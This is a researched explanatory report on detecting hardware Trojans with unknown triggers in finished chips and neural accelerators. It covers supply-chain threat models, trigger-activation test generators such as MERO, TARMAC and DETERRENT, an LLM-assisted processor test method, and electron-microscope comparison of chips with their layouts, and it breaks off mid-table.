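# Detecting hardware Trojans with unknown triggers in finished chips, including neural accelerators

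## Hardware Trojans and the defender's position after manufacture

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry that can be made during design, manufacture or delivery. It usually does nothing until a rare condition occurs. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, trace the first public discussion of the threat to the US Department of Defense in 2005, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA has since funded several programmes on trustworthy electronics. Nearly all the evidence about Trojans comes from chips and designs that researchers altered themselves. When Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, they knew of allegations but of no confirmed Trojan in a real product.

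A defender who holds a finished chip can run it, measure it, shine light into it or take it apart. How much these methods can establish depends on what the defender already trusts and on whether the Trojan can be detected before it acts.

### Trigger, payload and dormancy

Suppose a chip only adds two 32-bit numbers. Someone with access to its design inserts a few dozen extra logic gates that check the two inputs for one chosen pair of numbers. The extra gates flip the last bit of the sum when that pair arrives, and the chip adds every other pair correctly.

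A Trojan's trigger is the condition that makes it act, here the arrival of the chosen pair, and its payload is what it then does, here flipping the bit. The Trojan is dormant until the pair arrives, so the chip adds correctly despite the extra gates. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs, so trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

*Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, by Jain, Zhou and Guin, describes three classes of trigger. Combinational triggers respond to a set of values that occur at the same moment. Sequential triggers contain memory and wait for a series of events or for a counter to run out. Analog triggers build up charge on a tiny capacitor until it crosses a threshold. A trigger can also come from outside the chip's normal inputs, through a temperature sensor or an antenna. Once triggered, a Trojan may corrupt results, leak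 a secret key, slow the chip down or stop it altogether.

An always-on Trojan has no trigger and acts whenever the chip runs, for instance by continuously leaking data in a faint signal. Mukherjee, Rajendran and Chakraborty (2022), in *A comprehensive survey of physical and logic testing techniques*, also call a Trojan "always on" if it counts down by itself and then activates. A defender is better off treating the countdown as a trigger, because the chip behaves normally until the count ends.

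Sisejkovic and colleagues count changes that add, remove or bypass logic as hardware Trojans, but only if the changes are intentional, since the same change without intent is a fault. This requirement is hard to apply in practice. Inspecting a chip under a microscope or measuring its power use can show that it differs from its design, but the reason for the difference has to be inferred.

### From specification to delivery

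A digital chip begins as a specification of what it should do and how fast. Designers turn the specification into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. They usually buy some of the code from outside vendors, as ready-made blocks for common functions. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them. Each wire, together with everything it connects, is a net. The gates come from a library of standard cells, small pre-designed blocks that each perform one simple function, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1.

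A netlist does not specify where its cells sit on the chip, so further software positions them and routes the wires between them. This produces the layout, a drawing of each layer of the chip, usually in a file format called GDSII. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the spaces between the working cells. The layout goes to a foundry, the factory that prints the layers onto silicon wafers. Most chip companies own no foundry and send their layouts to another firm, often in another country. A packaging company then encloses each piece of silicon in a case with external contacts, technicians test the chips and load any keys or settings, and distributors and equipment makers pass them on to users.

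Sisejkovic and colleagues list who could interfere at each point in this chain. Inside the company that owns the design, the possible sources are a rogue employee, a corrupted design program, a bought-in block or an infected cell library. Many companies hire an external design house to produce the netlist or the layout, which carries the same risks without the owner's supervision. Foundry staff can alter the layout before production, or change the electrical properties of existing transistors without adding any. A packaging company cannot redesign the silicon, but it can put something extra in the package. An equipment maker can swap a genuine chip for an infected one.

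The study ranks these openings by scoring each for effort and impact. Effort rises with the amount of reverse engineering an attacker needs, from 1 for source code to 3 for a layout, and is halved if the work happens outside the owner's control. Impact is higher where the attacker has direct access to the design and works unsupervised. An external design house that holds the source code scores 0.5 for effort and 4, the maximum, for impact. A foundry that alters the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact. The researchers based the scores on their own judgement, not on measurements of real attacks.

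Two years later, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a similar ranking in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025). The worst case, in which hostile people at every relevant stage work together, has a severity of 10. The severity falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. Rekhi and colleagues consider the designer more dangerous because a designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that ordinary use will almost never set off, while a manufacturer has to squeeze extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find.

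Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a Trojan once the chip is in its package, whereas Sisejkovic and colleagues list altered packages and swapped devices as threats after the chip leaves the foundry. Most of this apparent contradiction is a matter of definition, since the NIST analysis by Rekhi and colleagues concerns malicious circuits inside the silicon. The broader list is safer for a buyer, because testing the silicon in one chip cannot detect a later substitution in a warehouse.

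### A trusted design or a suspect supplier

A defender with a finished chip can reduce this long list of suspects to three parties: the vendors of bought-in blocks, the developer who assembles the design, and the foundry. *Hardware Trojan* (Tehranipoor, 2021), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces a table by Xiao and colleagues that treats each party as either trusted or untrusted. Seven of the possible combinations include at least one untrusted party. The defender has a complete design that no untrusted party has touched in only one of these seven, where the foundry is the sole suspect.

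That design is a golden reference, meaning a chip, layout or model that the defender knows to be free of Trojans and can use for comparison. A company that designs its own chip and hires a foundry normally has one. *EVHA* (2022), an overview of automated visual inspection for chips, uses this threat model, with a trusted GDSII file and an untrusted foundry. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the layout is benign and that the risk comes from manufacture and transport. A laboratory can then try to check cell by cell whether the silicon matches the layout, without knowing anything about the trigger.

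A designer who trusts the layout still cannot assume that the finished chips match it. Many detection methods compare one working chip with another and need a physical specimen known to be clean, but the foundry that supplies the specimens is the party under suspicion. A designer can get around this by measuring a few chips and then dismantling them to check them against the layout, which destroys them. The result applies only to the chips examined. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to infect only a small part of a batch of at least 100 chips. If 5 chips in a batch of 100 carried a Trojan and the designer dismantled 3 at random, all 3 would be clean about 86% of the time.

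Comparing a chip with a trusted reference also depends on the reference being free of Trojans. If a Trojan entered through a third-party block or a corrupted design tool, the layout already contains it, and a foundry that follows the layout exactly will produce a chip that contains the Trojan and matches its reference.

Detection is harder when the supplier is suspect. Someone who buys a processor off the shelf typically has only the chip and its datasheet. According to *COVERT* (2026), a study of Trojan detection in such processors, existing techniques assume a golden design, access to the chip's internals, or the freedom to modify the design to make checking easier, and the buyer has none of these. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) notes that interpreting microscope images also becomes subjective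 without a trusted baseline.

A defender who has the layout can look for differences between it and the chip, but without one the defender has to decide whether any part of the chip does something it should not. Legitimate chips also contain plenty of undocumented circuitry for testing and repair. According to Tehranipoor, a specification sets bounds on ordinary bugs, but unwanted extra functions have no bound.

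Partial substitutes for a reference exist. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe a method where the buyer obtains two units of the same chip and compares their responses to the same inputs. This could expose a Trojan present in only one of them, if the trigger fires. If the designer put the Trojan into every unit, their responses will match.

### Why factory tests do not search for added logic

Every manufacturer tests its chips, but these tests do not settle whether a chip contains a Trojan, because they are designed to find defects such as a broken wire or a transistor that never switches. Most production tests are structural, meaning they check whether each part of the netlist is present and working. In the most common version, software models each net in turn as permanently stuck at 0 or at 1. To catch a net stuck at 0, the software computes inputs that should set the net to 1 and carry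 that value to a point where the tester can read it. To make this easier, engineers link the chip's storage elements into scan chains, through which a tester can load values and read them back.

The software lists possible faults from the designer's netlist. Gates added afterwards are not in that netlist, so no test pattern targets them. In the adder chip, the patterns would check every legitimate gate, but the chance that any pattern matched the attacker's chosen pair of inputs would be negligible. Functional tests, which check that the chip does its specified job, have the same gap. They confirm correct sums for a sample of inputs but cannot rule out a wrong sum for the rest.

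Even a test that fires the trigger may not reveal the Trojan. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the resulting error must also reach an output that the tester is watching. Some payloads never cause an error. For example, a Trojan that sends out data by radio can leave every output correct.

A moderate set of test patterns catches most manufacturing defects because they occur by accident, whereas an attacker chooses a Trojan's location and trigger condition. Jain and colleagues note that foundries carry out manufacturing tests themselves, so a hostile foundry can read the test patterns and design a Trojan that stays dormant under all of them. Researchers have therefore devised tests that concentrate on rare nets, which almost always hold the same value, on the assumption that an attacker would build a trigger from them. These tests usually require the netlist.

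Buyers further down the chain check even less. Thummala and colleagues describe routine acceptance as basic functional checks and use of standard test interfaces, with X-ray imaging or dismantling offered only for small samples and parts already under suspicion.

### Side channels and process variation

A dormant Trojan does not change a chip's outputs, but it still has physical effects. Its gates leak a little current and draw more when their inputs change, which can happen in a trigger circuit even if the trigger never fires. Any extra gate on a wire slows the signals it carries. Switching circuits also give off electromagnetic radiation and heat. Engineers call such quantities side channels because they reveal what a circuit is doing by means other than its intended outputs.

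Tehranipoor expresses the sensitivity of a current measurement as the difference between the altered chip's current and the original's, divided by the original's:

sensitivity = (I<sub>tampered</sub> − I<sub>original</sub>) / I<sub>original</sub> × 100%

The formula shows why small Trojans in big chips are hard to detect. If a Trojan raises the total current by 0.1%, the instrument has to resolve a change of one part in a thousand.

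Process variation is the main obstacle to detection, even with good instruments. The dimensions and switching voltages of transistors vary slightly between chips of the same design. If clean chips differ from one another by 5%, a 0.1% rise in one chip's total current is indistinguishable from normal variation. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many harmless chips as false positives. Mukherjee and colleagues add that even when a chip looks abnormal, it is difficult to attribute this to a Trojan with any certainty. Much side-channel research tries to reduce the background variation, for example by measuring one region at a time or comparing similar regions of a single chip.

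### The structure of a neural accelerator

A neural accelerator is a chip, or a block within a larger chip, that specialises in the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic repeats one operation, which multiplies an input by a stored number called a weight and adds the product to a running total. With inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A circuit that performs this operation is called a multiply-accumulate unit. Accelerators arrange thousands of these units in a regular grid and pass data between neighbours, so that many totals build up at once. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit had 65,536 units in a grid of 256 by 256. The grid is surrounded by buffers, which are on-chip memories that hold inputs and intermediate totals, and by control logic that schedules the movement of data.

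An accelerator's weights usually sit in separate memory chips and stream in as needed, so the same chip can run a translation model and later an image classifier. A defender can compare the thousands of identical units in the accelerator's grid with each other, but the control logic and memory interfaces are less repetitive, so they are harder to check this way. An attacker can also choose a trigger from an enormous range of weight and input values, and a factory test covers very few of them. A company that designs its own accelerator and sends it to a foundry can compare the finished chip with its layout, but a customer who buys a finished accelerator generally cannot.

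### What each family of method needs

Dismantling a chip gives the strongest evidence about that chip but no direct evidence about others. Sisejkovic and colleagues estimate that fully reverse engineering a complex design can take up to several months. Methods that leave the chip usable can cover more units, with less certainty about each. Some designers build in monitors to check for misbehaviour during use, but nobody can add them to a finished chip.

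| Family of method | Trusted design? | Trusted chip? | Destroys the sample? | Must the trigger fire? | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional and trigger-seeking tests | Netlist needed to aim at rare nets; otherwise a specification | No | No | Yes, and the effect must reach an output | Outputs |
| Power, emission and delay measurements | Helpful, for simulating a clean chip | Usually, unless a good simulation or self-comparison replaces it | No | No, though activity in the Trojan helps | Current, radiation, signal timing |
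| Electron-microscope comparison with the layout | Yes | No | Yes | No | Shapes and positions of cells |
| Netlist recovery and search | Helpful; without it, analysts must judge the logic itself | No | Yes | No | Gates and their connections |
| Optical probing of a running chip | Usually some design data, or working scan chains | No | No, but the silicon must be exposed | No | Switching activity at each location |

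## Calculation and simulation: can functional tests fire an unknown trigger?

A test of a chip's outputs can expose a Trojan only if the test activates the trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger has to try inputs at random or work out which ones are most likely to activate it.

### The odds of a lucky input

Suppose a trigger fires only when k conditions hold at once, and each holds in a fraction p of random tests. If the conditions are independent, a random test fires the trigger with probability p<sup>k</sup>.

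If a trigger watches four nets, each of which takes its rare value in one test out of ten (p = 0.1, k = 4), the chance of firing it is 1 in 10,000 per test. 100,000 random inputs will almost certainly fire it. With p = 0.01 and k = 8, the chance falls to 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>, and a tester running a billion tests a second would wait about 116 days on average. Loading each input through scan chains is much slower, and at 100,000 tests a second the average wait would exceed 3,000 years.

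A defender with the netlist could instead compute an input for every possible trigger, but there are too many. A design with 1,000 rare nets has about 41 billion combinations of four. *MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) estimates that even c880, a public test circuit with 451 gates, allows about a billion triggers of up to four nets.

The formula p<sup>k</sup> can be badly wrong because nets in a real circuit often depend on each other. Two nets that draw on the same signals may take their rare values together, which makes a trigger easier to fire than the formula suggests. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, sampled 1,000 eight-net triggers in the public circuit s35932. Each net took its rare value in fewer than one random test in ten, so if the nets were independent, 100,000 random tests would have at most about a 1 in 1,000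 chance of firing any given trigger. The random tests fired all 1,000 triggers. Dependence can also make a trigger harder to fire, since some nets rarely or never take their rare values together.

### Firing the trigger is not enough

The payload's error must also reach an output or scan chain that the tester reads, and other signals can block it on the way. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the gate outputs 0 whether or not the other input has an error.

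Chakraborty and colleagues therefore report two scores. Trigger coverage is the share of a sample of possible triggers that a test set activates, and Trojan coverage is the share whose effect also reaches an observed point. In the circuit c2670, 100,000 random inputs fired 92.6% of the sampled four-net triggers but exposed only 30.3% of the Trojans. The gap was smaller for the researchers' own tests, which on average fired 93.5% of the triggers and exposed 82.8% of the Trojans across eight circuits. Several later studies report only trigger coverage, so their scores overstate how many Trojans a tester would notice.

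An error that reaches an output is strong evidence. The tester compares the output with a simulation of the trusted design, so process variation does not blur the result as it does for power measurements. A clean, working chip cannot fail this comparison, though an ordinary manufacturing defect can also cause a failure.

### Triggers that wait for a series of events

A trigger with memory is even harder to fire. For example, a small counter might advance each time a rare condition occurs and set off the payload on the eighth occurrence. The tester would have to produce that condition eight times without resetting the chip.

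Chakraborty and colleagues simulated Trojans of this type with counters of up to 32 states. In the circuit s15850, 100,000 random tests fired 94.2% of triggers without a counter and 48.6% of those with a 32-state counter. The researchers' own tests fired 95.9% and 79.8%, respectively. In the circuit s35932, every trigger fired regardless of counter length.

A Trojan's counter can be much longer than 32 states. *Bomberman*, a study of time-delayed Trojans, describes "ticking timebomb" triggers that move closer to firing the longer the chip runs. If such a counter follows the chip's clock, no choice of inputs can speed it up, and a trigger that takes a month to count down will not fire in any shorter test. Scan chains are unlikely to help, because they give access to storage elements in the original design, and a foundry that adds a Trojan has no reason to connect its counter to them.

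### MERO: activating each rare net many times

To find the rare nets, researchers simulate the netlist with many random inputs, record how often each net is 0 or 1, and list every net that takes one value less often than a chosen threshold. A test activates a listed net if it sets the net to its rare value.

MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", aims to activate each listed net, meaning drive it to its rare value, at least N times, usually 1,000. It starts with a large set of random inputs, typically 100,000, and sorts them by how many rare nets each activates. It flips the bits of each input one at a time, simulates the circuit after each flip, and keeps the flip if it activates more rare nets. The modified input joins the test set if it activates a net that has not yet been activated N times.

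Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with a formula for S, the expected number of times that the tests fire a trigger made of q independent nets:

S = c × N × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × … × p<sub>q</sub>

Each p is the probability that one of the nets takes its rare value, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. The product starts at the second net because N already accounts for the first. If every p is 0.1, c is 1 and N is 1,000, the formula predicts 100 firings for a two-net trigger, one for a four-net trigger and 0.0001 for an eight-net trigger. Repetition therefore works well against short triggers but poorly against long ones.

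On eight public circuits with between about 1,000 and 6,500 nets, MERO's test sets averaged 14,534 inputs, 85% fewer than the 100,000 random inputs used for comparison, and fired 93.5% of sampled four-net triggers. Conventional tests for stuck nets fired 19.7%. However, the triggers were fairly easy to fire because the threshold for a rare net was 20%. In c2670, 297 of the 1,010 nets qualified as rare, and across the eight circuits random inputs alone fired 88.7% of the four-net triggers.

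### TARMAC: activating many rare nets at once

Lyu and Mishra's TARMAC searches for groups of rare nets that one input can activate together. An input that activates 50 rare nets fires every trigger made from those nets, including about 540 million eight-net combinations. With 200 rare nets, the number of eight-net combinations rises to about 55 trillion. MERO's inputs normally activated fewer than 50 rare nets, while TARMAC's activated many more in most circuits.

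To find these groups, TARMAC uses a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a list of logical conditions or proves that none exists. TARMAC picks a rare net at random, then tries the other rare nets in random order, keeping each one that the solver can activate together with all those already in the group. When no more nets fit, the solver produces an input for the whole group, and TARMAC starts again with another random net.

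Lyu and Mishra prove that one test for every such maximal group would fire every possible trigger made from the listed nets, and that no smaller set of tests could. Their example has four rare nets, A, B, C and D. One input activates A, B and C, another activates A and D, and a third activates B and D. These three tests are enough because no input activates C and D together or A, B and D together. The number of groups can grow exponentially in a large design, so TARMAC samples them and gives up the guarantee.

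A comparison of TARMAC with MERO on nine designs used 1,000 eight-net triggers in each and the same number of tests for both methods. The hardest cases were a memory controller and a small open-source MIPS processor, where a net counted as rare only if it took its rare value in under 0.5% of random tests. On the processor, MERO took about 76 hours to generate 25,042 tests, which fired 0.2% of the triggers. TARMAC generated the same number in under six hours, and they fired 95.6%.

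Lyu and Mishra report that TARMAC's coverage was on average 71 times MERO's. That figure is the mean of the ratios for each design, including 472 for the MIPS processor. Without the processor, the mean is about 14. Average coverage was 93.1% for TARMAC and 30.7% for MERO, a threefold difference.

### Reinforcement learning: TGRL, AdaTest and DETERRENT

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its choices to increase that reward. Several groups have used it to search for test inputs.

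TGRL (Pan and Mishra, 2021) learns which bits of an input to flip. *Trojan Playground* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2023) explains that TGRL's reward combines the number of activated nets with measures of how hard each net is to set and to observe. *AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that TGRL is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because it trains a model without making a sequence of decisions.

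Their own system, AdaTest, trains no model. It starts with inputs from a solver and proposes 200 candidate inputs in each round. Candidates score higher if they activate nets that earlier tests rarely activated, if those nets have favourable testability measures, and if they put the circuit into a state unlike earlier ones. AdaTest adds the 80 highest-scoring candidates to the test set. Chen and colleagues inserted 50 Trojans with three-net triggers into each circuit, one at a time. On c5315, AdaTest detected all of them with 1,300 tests, while MERO detected half with 9,265.

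AdaTest's results are hard to compare with the others. The program stops as soon as the inserted Trojan fires, which partly explains its small test sets. Chen and colleagues also use "trigger coverage" to mean the share of individual trigger nets that the tests activate. MERO reached 100% trigger coverage on c5315 but missed half the Trojans, so the detection rate they report is more useful.

Like TARMAC, *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) looks for large groups of compatible nets, but it learns how to build them. The program starts from one random rare net and adds others one by one. Each successful addition earns a reward equal to the square of the group's new size, which encourages the program to keep going as the search gets harder. A precomputed table of compatible pairs stops it from wasting attempts. A solver then turns the largest distinct groups into tests.

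Gohil and colleagues compared DETERRENT with random inputs, TARMAC, TGRL and the commercial test generator TestMAX, using 100 four-net triggers per circuit. On the MIPS processor, which has 23,511 gates, 25,000 random inputs fired none of the triggers. TARMAC fired all 100 with 25,000 tests, and DETERRENT fired 97 with 1,304. Across seven other circuits, they report that DETERRENT needed on average 169 times fewer tests than TARMAC or TGRL.

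Two circuits account for nearly all of that average. DETERRENT used 8 tests compared with 5,306 on c2670, and 6 compared with 3,083 on s35932. On the other five circuits, its test sets were smaller by a factor of between 1 and 5. The c2670 comparison also overstates DETERRENT's advantage over TARMAC, because Gohil and colleagues gave TARMAC as many tests as TGRL had used, not as many as TARMAC needed. Lyu and Mishra had already found that 200 TARMAC tests could fire every sampled eight-net trigger in that circuit.

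The results for c7552, a circuit of about 3,500 gates that adds and compares 32-bit numbers, show how much a score depends on the set-up.

| Study | Method | Nets per trigger | Rarity threshold | Tests | Triggers fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | MERO | 4 | 20% | 12,603 | 95.0% |
| Lyu and Mishra | MERO | 8 | 10% | 14,914 | 5.6% |
| Lyu and Mishra | TARMAC | 8 | 10% | 14,914 | 66.5% |
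| Gohil and colleagues | Random inputs | 4 | 10% | 9,357 | 10% |
| Gohil and colleagues | TARMAC | 4 | 10% | 9,357 | 73% |
| Gohil and colleagues | TGRL | 4 | 10% | 9,357 | 71% |
| Gohil and colleagues | DETERRENT | 4 | 10% | 5,910 | 85% |
| Chen and colleagues | MERO | 3 | About 11% | 1,916 | 50% (detected) |
| Chen and colleagues | AdaTest | 3 | About 11% | 1,600 | 100% (detected) |

### What trigger coverage measures

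All of these scores come from simulated Trojans, and in most of the studies the researchers drew the triggers at random from the same kind of rare nets that the tests target. A high score therefore means that the tests work if the attacker chooses triggers the way the researchers expect.

The adder in the previous section does not fit this expectation. Its trigger depends on 64 input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only the full combination is rare. Tests aimed at rare nets can still fire a trigger that includes a few ordinary nets. TARMAC fired eight of nine Trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection with many flawed entries. One of those eight had a 14-net trigger in which five nets were not rare. If each of those five had a 50% chance of taking the value the trigger needs, about one in 32 of the tests that activated the other nine would fire the trigger. For the adder's 64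 bits, the same reasoning gives one in 2<sup>64</sup>.

An attacker might also choose nets by how hard they are to control and observe. Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues trained a program to insert Trojans using measures of this difficulty, then ran DETERRENT's tests on four of the altered circuits. They gave DETERRENT a confidence score of 1.24, which implies that it found about 29% of the Trojans. Their own tests, which combine three rewards, found 87% on the same circuits. The comparison is uneven because they collected 20,000 inputs for each reward, whereas DETERRENT is designed to use as few tests as possible.

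Simulated Trojans can also be too easy to find. Sarihi, Jamieson and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Criteria Hardware Trojan Detection*, found that 20,000 random inputs exposed 99% of the Trojans in the circuit c432. Their trained detectors found 8% to 67% of them, depending on the reward and the size of the trigger. Even the rarest net in c432 took its rare value in 7% of random tests.

Coverage also doesn't measure the probability of catching a real attacker, because a real attacker does not choose a trigger at random. If a test set fires 97% of the sampled triggers, an attacker who knows the tests can choose from the remaining 3%. A foundry that runs the tests itself knows them. A designer can reduce the risk by generating new tests after the chips come back and running them outside the foundry. Methods that sample at random, such as TARMAC, suit this approach.

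The generators also need a netlist that matches the chip. Gohil and colleagues had TGRL's tests for three circuits but not the netlist versions the tests were written for, so they ran them on their own versions. The tests fired 5%, 8% and 58% of the triggers, and Gohil and colleagues blame the mismatch. A company that designed its own chip has the right netlist. Chen and colleagues suggest that other defenders could recover one by dismantling a chip, which would destroy that chip but let them test the rest.

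Chip size is another limit. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that industrial chips often contain hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, far more than the public circuits in these experiments. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) concludes that full coverage is infeasible at that scale because the number of cases to test grows exponentially with the number of rare signals.

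### COVERT: testing a processor without its netlist

The buyer of a finished processor has no netlist, so none of these generators will work directly. *COVERT*, published in January 2026, offers a way around this for processors whose instruction set (the list of commands that software can give a processor) is public. Processors that share an instruction set must handle many of the same events, such as arithmetic overflow or a program reading memory at a misaligned address. An event that is rare in an open design is probably rare in a closed one too, and so are the signals inside the chip that handle it.

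The researchers simulated an open processor design, mor1kx Cappuccino, running ordinary benchmark programs and recorded how often each internal signal changed or took its rarer value. For each rare signal, a script traced the logic back towards the instruction decoder. A language model used this trace to describe the event behind the signal, such as the completion of a cache refill, and to suggest how software could cause it.

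GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025, then wrote a short program for each event. The researchers' software compiled the program, simulated it, and checked whether the signal changed more often than it did under an empty program. After a failure, the software gave the model the error messages or examples of programs that had worked, and the model tried again. Newer models might succeed on more of the events.

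Two other open designs stood in for purchased processors. Marocchino has the same instruction set as the original but can execute instructions out of order. PicoRV32 has a different instruction set, RISC-V, so a language model translated the programs. The researchers ran about 360 programs on each. They used the designs' internal signals only to identify rare events and count how many the programs triggered.

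COVERT reports coverage of more than 80% for the "rarest 5% of events" on both processors. The 5% is a rarity threshold rather than a share of the events: a signal qualifies if it took its rarer value in at most 5% of clock cycles, and a group of wires qualifies if it changed in at most 5%. On Marocchino, 304 of 779 events met the threshold and the programs triggered 253 of them, or 83%. On PicoRV32 they triggered 86 of 101, or 85%. Coverage on Marocchino was complete for the part that decodes instructions but only 79% for the parts that fetch instructions and access memory. COVERT attributes this to the model's tendency to write small loops, which do not create the long, varied runs needed to disturb the cache.

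On Marocchino, the researchers also simulated triggers that need a sequence of events. Coverage stayed close to 100% in the decoding and arithmetic parts but fell to about 60% in the part that fetches instructions. A drop is expected because every event in the sequence has to occur. If a program set has a 79% chance of covering each of two independent events, it has only about a 62% chance of covering both.

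These figures count events, not detected Trojans. The researchers treat any single rare event as a possible trigger, although an attacker could require several conditions at once. They could also look inside the simulated processors to confirm that each event had occurred, whereas a buyer could only compare each program's output with what the instruction set prescribes. A payload that corrupts a result might show up in that comparison, but one that quietly leaks data would not. The researchers expect coverage to drop on processors with features their open design lacks, such as memory protection or error correction.

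## Real chips compared with their layouts under the electron microscope

Inspecting the silicon can reveal a Trojan without firing its trigger, because the Trojan's cells take up space even when inactive. In the adder from the first section, the gates that detect the chosen pair of numbers would most likely be where the layout has only filler. Comparing a sharp enough image of the chip with a trusted layout would show working logic there, even to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

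*A High Efficiency Hardware Trojan Detection Technique Based on Fast SEM Imaging* (Courbon, Loubet-Moundi and colleagues, 2015) describes an almost automatic inspection of this kind that uses images of a single layer of the chip. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues imaged chips from the back and searched for changes in the active layer, where the transistors are, using the layout as the golden reference.

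### Opening the chip and imaging it

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished devices, and their *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") describes the usual preparation. The laboratory first removes the package. Most packages are plastic and dissolve in acid, while a metal lid is milled off. Analysts often cut through one specimen to find each layer's thickness and material.

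The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, under a stack of metal wiring. To trace the wiring, analysts image each layer, then remove it with chemicals, abrasives or a beam of ions to expose the next. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, or they damage the next layer.

Checking which cells are present requires imaging only the lowest layer, so Puschner and colleagues worked from the back. They milled the underside of each chip, etched away more silicon with choline hydroxide, and imaged the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope. The microscope sweeps a narrow beam of electrons over the surface and forms a picture from the electrons that come back. It resolves much finer detail than a light microscope.

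In these pictures, the bright spots are vias, the small vertical connections between layers. The grey areas are trenches of insulator that separate the transistors. Most types of standard cell can be identified by their pattern of vias.

Each picture covers only a tiny part of the chip, so the 65 nm chip took 4,225 of them, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Neighbouring pictures overlap by 10%, which lets software stitch them into one large image.

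Endres Puschner told the university that a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

### Matching the images to the layout

The software reads the position and label of every cell from the GDSII file, then must find the same cell in the stitched image. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, so the researchers first had to find the right combination of flips and rotations. Small stitching errors had also distorted the image into a slight trapezoid, which they corrected with a perspective transformation. The software could then cut out a picture of each cell.

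Filler cells contain no vias, so wherever the layout has filler, the software suppresses noise and looks for bright spots with the size and contrast of a via. If it finds any, it reports a possible added cell.

Detecting a replaced cell is harder, because both the expected cell and the actual one have vias. The software uses one cell of each type as a template and flags any other cell labeled as that type that differs too much from it. Because some types look alike, the researchers added another comparison that uses only via positions.

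The templates come from images of the chip itself, so the software needs only the location, size and label of each cell. Puschner, Moos and colleagues published their data as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. The layout files in it contain little more than this information, and the labels are anonymised. A company could give an outside laboratory a similar file without disclosing its wiring.

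### Forty altered cells among 3.4 million

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four real chips from successively newer and denser manufacturing generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. They worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office and split into a "red team" that made the changes and a "blue team" that searched for them without knowing where they were.

The researchers could not alter finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctoral research, changed the design files instead. Each chip then differed from its altered file at ten random positions. Four held logic cells where the file showed filler, and six held a different type of cell from the one in the file. Across the four chips, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed.

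| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False positives, added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives, replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
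| Imaging time | About 34 hours | About 23 hours | About 53 hours | About 36 hours |
| Computing time | About 2 hours | About 3 hours | About 5 hours | About 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also flagged 517 unaltered cells, about one in 6,600, which is few enough to check by hand. Debris or dust caused 161 of these false positives.

The result for added cells is the most relevant to Trojans with triggers, because a trigger normally needs extra logic. The team found all 16 added cells, but the sample is small, and a method that misses one in six would still find all 16 about 5% of the time. However, a trigger usually takes several gates, and finding one of them is enough. At the same miss rate, the method would miss all of a group of five added cells about once in 8,000 attempts. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a hair lying across a row of cells could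 hide several at once.

The method only compares the layout file with the chip, so altering the file instead of the chip makes little difference. Choosing the changes at random matters more, because an attacker could deliberately swap cells that look alike.

### Why the 28 nm chip was harder

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested two causes, noisier images at this size and a larger cell library with more cells that could resemble each other. They could not tell how much each contributed.

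Three members of the original team and three other researchers reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026). For each cell type, they replaced the single template with an average of 50 examples, lining up the vias and keeping only those that appeared in most of the examples. This removed most of the noise. They then scored the similarity of any two cell types by the share of vias that matched. In one comparison, 12 of 16 vias matched, for a score of 0.75.

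Dorschel and colleagues also changed the rule for flagging a cell. Puschner and colleagues had flagged cells that fitted their labelled type badly, but the new rule flags a cell only if another type fits clearly better. A stray bright spot makes a cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false positive under this rule.

| Replaced cells | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
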